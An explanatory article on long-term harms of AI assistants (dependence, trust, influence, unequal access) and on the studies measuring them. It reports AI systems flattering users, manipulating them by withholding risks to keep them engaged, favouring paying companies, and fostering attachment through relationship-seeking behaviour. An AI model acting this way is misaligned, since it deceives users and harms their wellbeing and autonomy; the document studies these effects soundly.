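# Long-term and society-wide harms from AI assistants: dependence, trust, influence and unequal access

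## What are the slow and society-wide harms of AI assistants?

An AI assistant is a general-purpose AI system that people talk to in ordinary language to get answers, advice or help with tasks. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as companion chatbots such as Replika, which people use mainly for company. Most safety tests of assistants check one answer or one conversation, for instance for factual errors or dangerous instructions. These tests miss two kinds of harm. One builds up in a person over weeks, months or years of use, as habits, skills, beliefs and attachments change. The other arises when some people and countries have good assistants while others have poor ones or none.

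Ruth, an invented example, manages rented flats for a small agency. In January she starts using an assistant to draft awkward emails to tenants. By spring she drafts everything with it, and in the evenings she tells it about quarrels with her sister. It usually takes her side. By December, a letter that once took her ten minutes takes an hour if she writes it alone, she rings her sister less, and she feels uneasy on days when the service is down. Someone who read the whole year's conversations might not find a single reply that broke a rule.

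Joseph repairs roofs and bids for council contracts. He has never used an AI assistant, and he writes each bid himself over a weekend. His competitors now use assistants to produce a bid in an hour, so they enter more tenders, and their bids cover every line of the council's scoring sheet. Joseph's roofs are as good as before, but he wins fewer contracts, and no conversation log shows this harm because he isn't a user.

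Neither case is necessarily harmful. Ruth may be glad to stop writing letters, and the council may be getting better value. To find out, someone would have to follow Ruth for the year and count Joseph, who is currently left out.

### The terms

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length study written mostly at Google DeepMind, defines an assistant more narrowly than the opening of this section does. It defines one as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in line with that user's expectations. For example, to book a restaurant, the assistant asks about cuisine, checks the calendar, searches the web and fills in the form. This section's wider definition also includes systems that only talk, because people can form a habit of using those too.

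Non-users include both people who are excluded from using assistants and people who choose not to use them. Joseph might be unable to afford a subscription, or he might dislike assistants. He loses the same contracts either way, but the remedy would differ.

*Emotional dependence* is attachment to an assistant that shows as distress at separation or a growing wish to return to it. Gabriel and colleagues place attachment on a spectrum. Mild attachment resembles a child's fondness for a toy, and they reserve "dependence" for users who find it very hard or impossible to part with the technology. They worry mainly that a person who cannot leave is easier to manipulate. The relationship is also lopsided, because the assistant has no feelings and the user's anger or disappointment has no consequences for it.

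*Practical dependence* means being unable to do a task as well as before, or at all, without the assistant. Ruth has lost some of a skill. A person can also lose a fallback. In an example of what Gabriel and colleagues call "material dependence", a visually impaired user decides not to register for a support programme that would help with getting around the city, because the assistant already does this and will presumably continue to. Such dependence is not wrong in itself (people depend on their glasses), but on their account it becomes an ethical problem when the developer accepts no matching duty to keep the service running or to limit the harm if it stops.

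Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how reliable the assistant is on the task at hand. An assistant that deserves trust with a recipe may not deserve it with a tax return. Trust can also be too low, so that people pass up good help. Gabriel and colleagues distinguish trust in an assistant's competence from trust that the assistant and its developer will act in the user's interests. If an assistant favours companies that pay to be recommended, a user may be right that it can book a holiday but wrong that it picks hotels to suit them.

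*Overreliance* is accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong or when checking was warranted. A tenant who signs a lease based on an assistant's summary, without checking it against the lease, has over-relied even if the summary was right.

*Influence* covers any change that an assistant brings about in what people believe, want or do. Gabriel and colleagues sort it by method:

- Rational persuasion gives people reasons.
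- Manipulation bypasses their reasoning, for example by playing on a known bias.
- Deception aims at a false belief.
- Coercion leaves no acceptable alternative.
- Exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances.

A fitness assistant that lists the benefits of exercise for the heart is persuading the user, while one that withholds the risks of overtraining so that the user keeps coming back is manipulating them. This distinction works best for single acts, though its creators concede that even some of those may be hard to classify in practice. It is harder still to classify a year of small nudges that are each harmless on their own.

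*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to affirm users' views regardless of merit. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations General Assembly established in 2025, links such behaviour to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Gabriel and colleagues describe a slower harm, in which people whose AI companions always agree with them have less reason to question their own assumptions and may come to expect other people to agree as readily. This prediction rests on a philosophical argument from virtue ethics and needs testing.

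### Why tests of the model miss both harms

Gabriel and colleagues divide evaluation into three layers. Capability tests examine the system's outputs, interaction tests examine what happens to the people who use it, and tests of broader systems examine effects on society, the economy and the environment.

Measurements of false information can differ widely between layers. A researcher can count how often an assistant makes false statements, measure how often users believe them, or track whether falsehoods spread more widely as more people take up assistants. An assistant that rarely errs could mislead more people than one that errs constantly, if people have stopped checking its answers because of its good record.

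Ruth's problem belongs to the interaction layer and Joseph's to the layer of society. Tests of the model can't measure how Ruth is affected, but they can still offer early hints of both kinds of harm. They can check whether a model claims to have a family or preferences of its own, which might encourage attachment, or whether it performs worse in some languages, which points to unequal service later.

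Even a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule) built from real conversations has this limit. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) takes its cases from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and scores models for violations of a design code for social AI. In its multi-turn cases, the earlier replies are ChatGPT's originals, so the benchmark measures how a model responds partway through a conversation with another system, but not how the conversation would have developed with the model's own replies. *EUDAIMONIA* acknowledges this and calls for studies of real use that observe attachment and dependence over time.

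Including users in an evaluation helps only if the study lasts long enough. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for describing evaluations of AI systems together with their users, separates studies that last minutes or hours from those that last days, months or years. Over the longer span, users change how they understand and use the system. Short studies also suffer from the novelty effect, in which people respond to a thing partly because it is new. A one-week study of Ruth in January would have correctly found that she was writing better emails in less time, but it would have been of little help in predicting her situation in December.

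*Long-term Measurements* (2026), by researchers from Google, Cornell and Stanford, argues that research on language models should move from scoring text towards measuring cognitive, developmental and emotional changes in people, using methods borrowed from the social sciences. It also proposes that developers use these measurements to catch problems as they form.

This work is rare partly because it costs money. Gabriel and colleagues say it requires time, participants, skill in experimental design, suitable interfaces and ethical review, some of which are scarce in companies that build assistants. They suggest extending the remit of the user-testing teams that most of these companies already have. For effects on society, they recommend evaluation by public bodies and other outsiders, who know more about economies than AI developers do, but they acknowledge in passing that outside evaluators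 may lack access to the assistants or the relevant data.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also wants evaluators to examine the whole deployed system, with its tools, environment and users, instead of the model alone. Such a test would cover Ruth, but probably still not Joseph, since he isn't a user.

### What it means to lack access

The chapter on access in Gabriel and colleagues sets out three situations, which can all exist at once around the same product.

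In the first, some people have *no access*, perhaps because the system is behind a paywall or open only to members of an institution. The chapter's example is an assistant that helps applicants write better college essays and so win places that others also wanted. People without access may still benefit, for example from medicines that an assistant helped researchers develop faster. According to the chapter, such benefits tend to follow existing inequalities, as Covid-19 vaccines did.

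Other people have *inferior access*, such as a slow connection, a free tier with fewer functions, or a system that works poorly with the way they speak. Gabriel and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mengesha and others of voice assistant users who speak African American Vernacular English. When the systems failed, these users changed the way they spoke, and some felt alienated. Developers also find it harder to detect a failure when users have learned to work around it.

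The remaining situation is access *only to a harmful system*. The chapter's hypothetical example is police officers who arrest the wrong person because their assistant is worse at telling Black people apart. The example is slightly odd, since the officer is the user and the person arrested probably is not. The category seems to cover both people harmed by a bad tool they use themselves and people harmed when someone with power over them uses one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives a real case of the first kind, from machine translation. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, software has turned intravenous "antibiotics" into "insecticides" and smallpox into syphilis. A patient who reads only Tigrinya may be unable to notice that the software has confused two diseases.

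Gabriel and colleagues also distinguish direct from indirect inaccessibility. It is direct when a person cannot get the assistant itself, for example because they cannot buy a smartphone. It is indirect when they cannot get some other good or opportunity, for example because a hospital takes appointments only through an assistant. The remedies differ. A cheap phone might solve the first problem, while the hospital could solve the second by keeping a receptionist. Joseph's loss is indirect, because he is missing out on contracts. Gabriel and colleagues warn that opting out may stop being a real choice if enough organisations make assistants the normal way to reach them.

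Nor is access a matter of simply having the product or not. The chapter borrows four layers from the scholar Jan van Dijk, who developed them for digital technology in general:

| Layer | What it involves | An example with assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Wanting the technology and trusting it | A retired teacher thinks assistants are a fad and never tries one |
| Device | Owning the equipment | A family of five shares one old phone |
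| Skills | Knowing how to operate it | A man types two-word searches and gets generalities back |
| Use | What people do with it | One student has the assistant quiz her; another has it write his essays |

Policies that only supply devices can fail. Gabriel and colleagues argue that One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave laptops to children in poorer countries, largely failed because expectations formed in Western nations did not fit the places where the laptops went.

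Countries can also become dependent. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI argues that a country which relies on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain access to AI but lose practical control over the technology's standards, its safeguards and how well it fits local needs.

### Where the two harms meet

The students in the table have the same device and the same subscription, so they are equal by most measures of access. If success were measured by subscriptions, the student who has the assistant write his essays would be counted as a success, even though he may be losing the ability to write them himself.

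Both harms arise because assistants are useful. If they were useless, Ruth would have given hers up by February and Joseph would have missed nothing. The better they get, the more reason Ruth has to hand over her work, and the further behind Joseph may fall. This makes it hard to help both. Giving Joseph a cheap and capable assistant exposes him to Ruth's risks, while strict limits on use to protect Ruth would also hold back people who have much to gain.

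Gabriel and colleagues mostly discuss unequal access and overdependence separately. In their chapter on access, they assume that assistants benefit people with full access, and mention only in a footnote that good access may lead to addiction or overdependence. This is a reasonable simplification for a chapter about inequality, but it obscures the conflict between widening access and limiting overdependence.

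The connection between an assistant's usefulness and these harms is only a tendency. An assistant that teaches well could be very useful and leave its users more capable. People may become emotionally dependent on an assistant that isn't very competent, because its company can be enough. Some people who don't use assistants will benefit from what users do.

### The gap in the evidence

Nobody can yet say with confidence how large either harm is. On 1 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) released the preliminary report of its 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, presenting it as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI. The panel lists effects on individuals and on society among the areas where it cannot draw firm conclusions. It says the existing evidence captures "snapshots" but "not the cumulative trajectory".

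The panel counts engagement metrics, documented harms and case studies as snapshots. An engagement metric could show how often Ruth opens the application, but not whether she can still write a letter. Harms are documented only when somebody notices and reports them, so sudden, dramatic harms are more likely to be recorded than gradual ones. A case study can describe Ruth in detail without showing how many people are like her. The panel also says that little is understood about how individual conversations affect outcomes such as civic participation and social cohesion.

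The evidence on AI's impacts comes disproportionately from high-income, English-language settings, so it is thinnest in many of the places where access is worst. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. The panel describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get it too late for action to help. Slow harms make this dilemma worse because the effect of a year's use takes at least a year to observe, and by then the assistant may have gone through several new versions.

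## How can an effect that takes months be measured?

To find out how a year of using an assistant affected Ruth, a researcher would have to compare her life at the end of that year with what it would have been without the assistant. Researchers can't observe that alternative, so they substitute something they can observe, such as other people's lives or Ruth's own at an earlier date. They mostly use four designs.

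- In a *randomised trial with repeated sessions*, researchers divide people into groups by chance, give each group a different assistant or task, and have everyone come back daily or weekly. The groups should be alike on average at the start, so a difference at the end that is too large to be luck probably comes from what the researchers gave them.
- In a *panel survey*, researchers put the same questions to the same people several times, months apart, and leave their use of assistants alone.
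- In an *analysis of usage logs*, a company or its partners count things in conversations that users have already had.
- In a *comparison of one exposure with many*, one group uses the assistant once and another uses it repeatedly, and both answer the same questions at the end of the same period.

Trials are the best of these methods for showing cause, but they are expensive and participants have to follow rules, so most last only a few weeks. Panels and logs can cover ordinary use for longer, but the people in them choose how much to use an assistant, and lonely people may choose differently from contented ones.

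### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of ChatGPT by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, with 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages. Each participant used text, a neutral voice with a distant and professional manner, or a more engaging voice. Their daily conversations were personal (about a treasured memory, for example), non-personal (how to budget) or open-ended, with no set topic. Combining the three modes with the three conversation types made nine groups of about 109 people each.

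All participants agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Questionnaires tracked their loneliness, how much they socialised with real people, their emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use they struggled to control and that interfered with the rest of their lives.

Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a statistically significant effect, so the differences between groups could have been due to chance, though the study could also have missed a small effect. However, participants who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, whichever group they were in. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), adds that most participants aimed for the required minimum use while a few went far beyond it. The heaviest users were socialising less by the end of the month,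 and their dependence had grown.

The researchers randomly assigned only the modes and topics. Participants chose how much they used the assistant, so the experiment does not establish that heavy use makes people lonely.

Suppose that 100 people all start the month with a loneliness score of 2 on a scale from 1 to 4, and that the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. In the second week, 20 of them split up with a partner, which raises their score to 3. They also have more free time in the evenings, so 15 of the 20 become heavy users, compared with 35 of the other 80.

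| | 50 heavy users | 50 light users |
|---|---|---|
| Split up with a partner (score 3) | 15 | 5 |
| Did not split up (score 2) | 35 | 45 |
| Average loneliness at the end | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The heavy users end up lonelier, although the chatbot had no effect on their loneliness. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not help, because everyone started with a score of 2. A researcher who had asked about break-ups would see that heavy and light users with the same history have the same score, but it is hard to think of everything that might happen to people in a month. A better test would randomly assign the amount of use as well, for instance by telling some people to talk to the chatbot for five minutes a day and others for an hour.

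None of this shows that heavy use is harmless, because this part of the trial could have produced the same averages even if the chatbot did make people lonelier.

The abstract of the first version, from March 2025, reported that voice chatbots at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank at high levels of use. Phang and colleagues report similar results from an analysis that holds the length of use constant. That adjustment can undo the benefit of randomising, because people decided how long to talk after they had met their chatbot. Those who spent an hour a day talking to an engaging voice may have differed from those who spent an hour a day typing. The revised abstract's finding of no significant effect from the assigned conditions is safer to rely on.

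Over the month, participants became less lonely on average, but they also socialised less. It is unclear whether ChatGPT caused these changes, because every group used it. Better weather or the habit of answering questions about their mood might have cheered people up. Phang and colleagues say they would add a group without a chatbot next time. They also first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so their baseline already includes any change during that week.

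Other trials do have such a group. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which had 183 participants, one group chatted with a companion for ten minutes a day over 21 days while the other played word games for the same time. The games gave both groups a daily activity on a screen. Without them, the researchers could not have separated the effect of the companion from that of having something to do every day.

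### What usage logs add

A trial of a thousand people will include few of the most attached users, and it makes every participant follow a schedule. To see ordinary use, Phang and colleagues also analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations. To protect privacy, they used a language model instead of human readers to answer set questions about each conversation, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether the assistant had used a pet name. They call such signs "affective cues".

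The study tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode over three months. Most of the cues were rare for most of these users, appearing, for example, in less than 1% of their conversations. The cues appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users, and a small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would almost completely hide this minority. Over time, the share of conversations with these cues mostly held steady or fell, but it rose for a small group.

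Logs alone can also mislead about causes, which the trial helped to check. In a separate sample of almost 400,000 conversations, most cues turned up three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text, there was no clear evidence that voice produced more cues. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice.

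Selecting heavy users also makes later declines harder to interpret. People entered the group on a day when they ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages. More ordinary days usually follow an exceptional one, so part of any decline may be regression to the mean rather than a change in the person.

Phang and colleagues suspect that regression to the mean also explains a puzzling result from the trial. The least sociable participants used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and people who used it more tended to socialise less by the end (−0.22). Yet the least sociable participants tended to socialise more by the end (−0.07 between the starting level and the change). Someone who signs up in an unusually solitary week will probably report a more sociable one later, with or without a chatbot.

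The logs contain little about users' lives away from the screen, and nothing about events such as a bereavement or a new job, so the researchers also surveyed users and received 4,076 replies. People who called ChatGPT a friend showed more affective cues in their conversations, which suggests that the automatic labels reflect real differences between users. But users chose whether to answer, and only about 400 had both completed the survey and held most of their conversations in English, the only language the labelling covered.

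### Which came first, the chatbot or the loneliness?

A panel survey can provide evidence about the direction of cause without assigning participants to groups. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that half of the 2,149 participants lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. They answered up to four surveys, four months apart. In any one survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots socially, for example for company, regular chats or advice on life decisions.

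Suppose the surveys fall in January, May, September and the following January. To test whether loneliness leads to chatbot use, a researcher compares people who used chatbots equally in January and checks whether those who were lonelier that month used them more in May. To test the reverse, the researcher compares people who were equally lonely in January and checks whether those who used chatbots more in January were lonelier in May. This matching matters because someone who is lonely in January will probably still be lonely in May, whether or not they use a chatbot. The researcher then repeats both comparisons for the later surveys.

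Loneliness in May can't have caused chatbot use in January, but a third factor could have caused both, like the break-ups in the invented example. Folk and Dunn asked participants about major life events. According to Hedrih, those who had been through a break-up tended to feel less socially connected four months later but did not use chatbots more. Break-ups therefore don't seem to explain both in this group, though other causes that nobody asked about might.

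The researchers measured loneliness in two ways, and the results differed. The first measure was a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt. Isolated people later used chatbots more, and heavier chatbot users later felt more isolated, so the effect seemed to run in both directions. On the second, a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

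The two measures may capture different things. A woman with a close family and a busy social life can feel that nobody understands her, and a chatbot might affect that feeling without changing how connected she is overall. Folk and Dunn also describe the broader measure as more stable. If people's scores barely move in four months, there is little change for chatbot use to predict, and the study could miss a modest effect.

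Alternatively, the single question may have produced a false alarm, because one question measures loneliness only roughly. Two men might both tick "sometimes" in January even though one is lonelier and more likely to open a chatbot. If he does, and then answers "often" in May, the analysis will treat him as someone who started out as lonely as the other man and became lonelier after using a chatbot. A better measure of loneliness would have shown the difference between them in January.

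The finding that isolated people seek out chatbots appeared on both measures, so it is firmer than the finding that chatbots then deepen isolation, which depends on one question. The researchers urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

A panel loses its benefit when researchers measure cause and effect in the same survey. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, twice about a year apart. They argue that continued use goes with lower well-being because it displaces time with other people. But they asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside well-being. Unhappy people might equally see less of their friends and talk to characters instead.

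### One session against many

Most laboratory studies of chatbots measure first impressions, when novelty may account for part of the appeal. Comparing people who use a chatbot once with people who use it repeatedly can show how much of an effect depends on repetition. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults had a conversation every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 had a single conversation and took an exit survey a month later.

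If only the daily group changes, neither a single encounter nor the passing of a month can explain it. But the two groups took part in separate trials, and people weren't randomly assigned between them, so the groups may have differed from the start. The daily group also did regular tasks for a month, and these could explain a change instead of the AI. People in the single-session group could also use ChatGPT at home.

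Novelty can also distort a comparison between two assistants if one is newer to people than the other. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode. So many people in the voice groups were trying something new, while those in the text group were mostly doing something familiar.

### What goes wrong over a year

Many participants drop out of long studies. The MIT and OpenAI trial recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it. Zhang and colleagues began with 1,182 users of Character.AI and had 439 a year later. People with higher well-being were less likely to return, and so were the heaviest users, which is a problem for a study of heavy use. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) contacted 149 people a year after a five-week experiment and got answers from 114. The 35 who didn't answer were younger and more impulsive,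 and 74% of them had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who answered. Statistical corrections can account for such differences only if researchers recorded them.

Paying participants helps to keep them in a study, but it changes who takes part and what they do. The MIT and OpenAI trial paid $100 for completion. Someone paid to talk to an assigned voice about an assigned topic may form less of a bond than someone who chose to talk to it, and Phang and colleagues expect that this reduced the emotional use they could measure. Studies still lose some paid participants. Almost 60% of the people in the first Character.AI survey had left Prolific, the website that recruited them, by the time of the second, so the researchers could not contact them.

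Nearly all the outcomes are self-reported. People may misremember the past four months, or prefer not to admit that a chatbot is their main company. The questions can also change. Zhang and colleagues first asked people to name their main reason for using chatbots and later had them rate several reasons, which makes the answers hard to compare. Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the end, so they can tell who had more of it but not whether anyone had got worse.

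An assistant can change during a study that lasts months. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, excessively sycophantic, and in the same month ChatGPT gained a memory that carried over between chats. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), an analysis of 185 reports, found that the onset of psychological harm clustered in the six months from that April, though growing use of chatbots might also explain this. A study that followed the same people through those months would have mixed the effects of time with the effects of the update. Zhang and colleagues could not find out whether Character.AI had altered its models between September 2024 and May 2026. Researchers can avoid the problem by running a fixed model themselves, as Kirk and colleagues did with Llama 3.1, but by the time they publish, most people will be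 using newer models.

It is also getting harder to find people who have never used AI. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, a third of the daily group had already used it for company, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. In the experiment that Suh and colleagues followed up, the comparison group carried on using the internet and AI as usual, so the experiment compared extra use with ordinary use. A year later, the two groups showed no detectable difference. Five weeks of emotional conversations may have no lasting effect, or both groups may have come to use AI in much the same way during that year.

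Recruiting only people who have never used an assistant would not solve this, because they probably differ from users in age, income or attitude. Asking users to stop for a month creates a group without AI, but it measures the effect of giving AI up, which may differ from the effect of never having used it.

### How long the studies have run

Most trials have assigned people's use for a few weeks, as in the three-week trial of sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a longer comparison, which followed up with a Replika group after one, three and five months. The control group had counselling and extra attention from teachers, so the study compared Replika with human support rather than no support. Evidence on longer periods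 comes from people who chose their own level of use, such as the 3,533 Japanese adults in *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*.

| Study | Design | People | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Randomised trial | 981 | 4 weeks |
| Phang and colleagues | Usage logs of heavy voice users | About 6,000 | 3 months |
| *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* | Cohort | 3,533 | 6 months |
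| Folk and Dunn | Panel, four surveys | 2,149, of whom 979 answered every survey | 12 months |
| Zhang and colleagues | Panel, two surveys | 439 | 12 months on average |
| Suh and colleagues | Follow-up of a five-week experiment | 114 | About 14 months |

The longest of these studies lasted about 14 months and had 114 participants at the end, while someone who started using ChatGPT when it came out in late 2022 has now used it for four years. Even the year-long panels often begin after participants have been using a service for some time. Half of the people in the first Character.AI survey had already used it for more than a year, so any effects from that period came before the first measurement.

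## Do people become emotionally dependent on assistants with repeated use?

A person who talks to an assistant every evening may simply enjoy it. To tell enjoyment from dependence, psychologists separate *liking*, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from *wanting*, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may feel a strong urge to play a slot machine long after it has stopped being fun.

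If Ruth comes to enjoy her evening chats about her sister less over the year but misses them more, that is a warning sign of dependence, because pleasure no longer explains why she keeps coming back. If she enjoys them more and looks forward to them more, she has found something she likes. If they bore her and she stops thinking about them, she will probably give them up.

Pleasure can fade without anything being wrong. Couples tend to lose the excitement of their first months together while their attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues accept this but argue that a maturing human relationship also brings benefits. Their trials therefore measured whether people felt better understood and whether their health improved, as well as how much they liked and wanted the assistant.

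### How a steering vector sets the strength

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary how strongly an assistant seeks a relationship with the user while changing as little else as possible. They define a relationship-seeking assistant as one that jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had life experiences, reveals more about itself over time and acts as if it were personally invested in the user. A written instruction to be warm is the obvious way to produce this behavior, but a user can undo it by asking the assistant to behave differently.

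They used a steering vector instead. A language model represents the conversation internally as long lists of numbers, which pass through a series of layers as it composes a reply. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, each pair answering the same message, with one reply relationship-seeking and the other aloof. They used these pairs to train another list of numbers, the steering vector. Adding it to the model's own numbers at a particular layer makes the relationship-seeking reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the aloof reply more likely.

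Researchers can adjust the vector's strength by multiplying it by any number before adding it. The trials used five settings: at +1 the model received the whole vector, at +0.5 it received half, at 0 it behaved as normal, and at −0.5 and −1 it became colder and more formal. In tests, simulated users asked the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation. Models that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered ones shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

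Before the trials, 297 people rated conversations at different settings. As the setting rose, they found the assistant steadily more sociable and only slightly less coherent. However, the vector also raised the model's score on tests of sycophancy, from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trials used a slightly narrower range of settings, but they still measured the combined effect of sociability and sycophancy.

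Commercial assistants have been moving up the same scale. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the scores rose by almost one point out of ten per year. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a setting of about +0.28.

### What four weeks of conversation did

The 2,028 people in the main trial talked to their version of the assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday, while the 1,506 in the other trial had a single session. Participants were randomly assigned a setting, a topic (personal matters or UK policy), and an assistant that either did or did not remember earlier conversations.

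After each conversation, participants rated the assistant from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking versions and risen for the relationship-avoiding ones. Participants never found the relationship-seeking versions noticeably more helpful.

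Wanting, by contrast, rose during the study. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking ones. On average, it was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones. Participants' sense that the assistant understood them fell over the same period. It also fell faster with the relationship-seeking versions, though it was still about 10 points higher with them on average.

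Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. This could be attachment that becomes visible only when someone has to give a thing up. But the question had been about a weekend break for the previous three weeks, and that Friday it was about the end of daily access. People might be a little sad when any pleasant month-long activity ends. The difference in how fast distress rose was also only just statistically significant, so the 6-point gap between the versions is stronger evidence than the trend.

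Liking, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of around +0.5 and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the theory that robots which look almost human make people uneasy. A user might enjoy an assistant that makes jokes but be put off by one that claims to have had a childhood. The trial tested only five settings, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain, but the typical model from 2025 was already more than halfway to it.

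#### The goodbye test

People may not report their feelings accurately, so the researchers also observed their behavior. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would be shut down. Participants could say goodbye to their assistant or finish immediately. Their wage was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay.

About 44% said goodbye. They had reported much more separation distress than the others, averaging 65.6 against 35.9, which suggests that the question about sadness measured something real. But people are often polite to machines, and some may have said goodbye out of habit. The single-session trial helps to check this. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session, which is equivalent to a rise from 28% to 44%. Differences between the participants in the two trials may explain part of that gap.

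The test's results on warmth were less clear. Goodbyes were most common at the moderately warm setting but also fairly common at the coldest one, so the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average. At the coldest setting, 15.8% of those who said goodbye felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings, perhaps because some had hoped for a kinder farewell.

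#### No gain in health

Participants felt slightly better straight after talking to a relationship-seeking assistant than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, but this advantage also faded. After the month, the researchers compared two broad scores. One covered depression, anxiety and general well-being, and the other covered loneliness and social connection. Neither differed between the warm and cold versions, and the estimates were precise enough to make a benefit of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people typically differ from the average.)

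People who discussed their personal lives for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session trial, the policy group had improved and the personal group had stayed about the same. If that comparison is fair, the personal conversations did no direct harm but took up time that could have been better spent.

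Participants noticed when the assistant remembered them, but this did not make them like it more or improve their health.

### One more person in 23

Averages can hide opposite changes in different people, so Kirk and colleagues also checked whether each participant's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 45.2% |
| Down | Down | 18.1% |
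| Up | Down | 13.8% |
| Down | Up | 23.0% |

People in the bottom row show what the researchers call signals of dependency formation. This label depends only on the direction of each trend, so someone who liked the assistant very slightly less and missed it very slightly more would count. It is not a diagnosis, and nobody examined these participants for loss of control, neglected work or broken friendships. The largest group liked the assistant more and wanted it more, which is the usual pattern for something people enjoy.

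Relationship-seeking assistants made the pattern in the bottom row more common. Kirk and colleagues report a "number needed to harm" of 23, meaning that for every 23 people who talk to a relationship-seeking assistant instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one extra person would be expected to show the pattern.

To calculate this number, divide 1 by the difference in risk. Working backwards, 1 ÷ 23 is about 0.043, so the risk rose by roughly 4 percentage points. The researchers also report an odds ratio of 1.28, and the two figures fit together if the risk went from about 20% to about 24%:

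- A risk of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.
- Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of 0.32.
- Odds of 0.32 correspond to a risk of 0.32 ÷ 1.32, or about 24%.

In a group of 23 people, between four and five would show the pattern with a cold, relationship-avoiding assistant, and between five and six with a warm one. This difference of one person in 23 comes from comparing two kinds of assistant, with no comparison to people using no AI. It therefore doesn't show how many users become dependent, or how many of the 20% would have been better off without any assistant.

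Talking about personal matters instead of policy also had a number needed to harm of 23. The number was 11 for people who had personal conversations with a warm assistant, compared with those who discussed policy with a cold one, a rise of about 9 percentage points. This combination is closer to how people use companion chatbots, and its result has the strongest statistical support of the three (p = 0.002). The result for warmth alone had a p-value of 0.025 on a one-sided test, which checks only for an increase. A two-sided test would have put it right at the usual threshold of 0.05.

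### When an assistant always agrees

An assistant could also affect how people feel about each other. The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to four groups. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship, with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, and the fourth had no assistant. The assistants all ran on GPT-4o and had no memory of earlier conversations.

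People who used the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. This difference is small. A randomly chosen user of the neutral assistant would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic one about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

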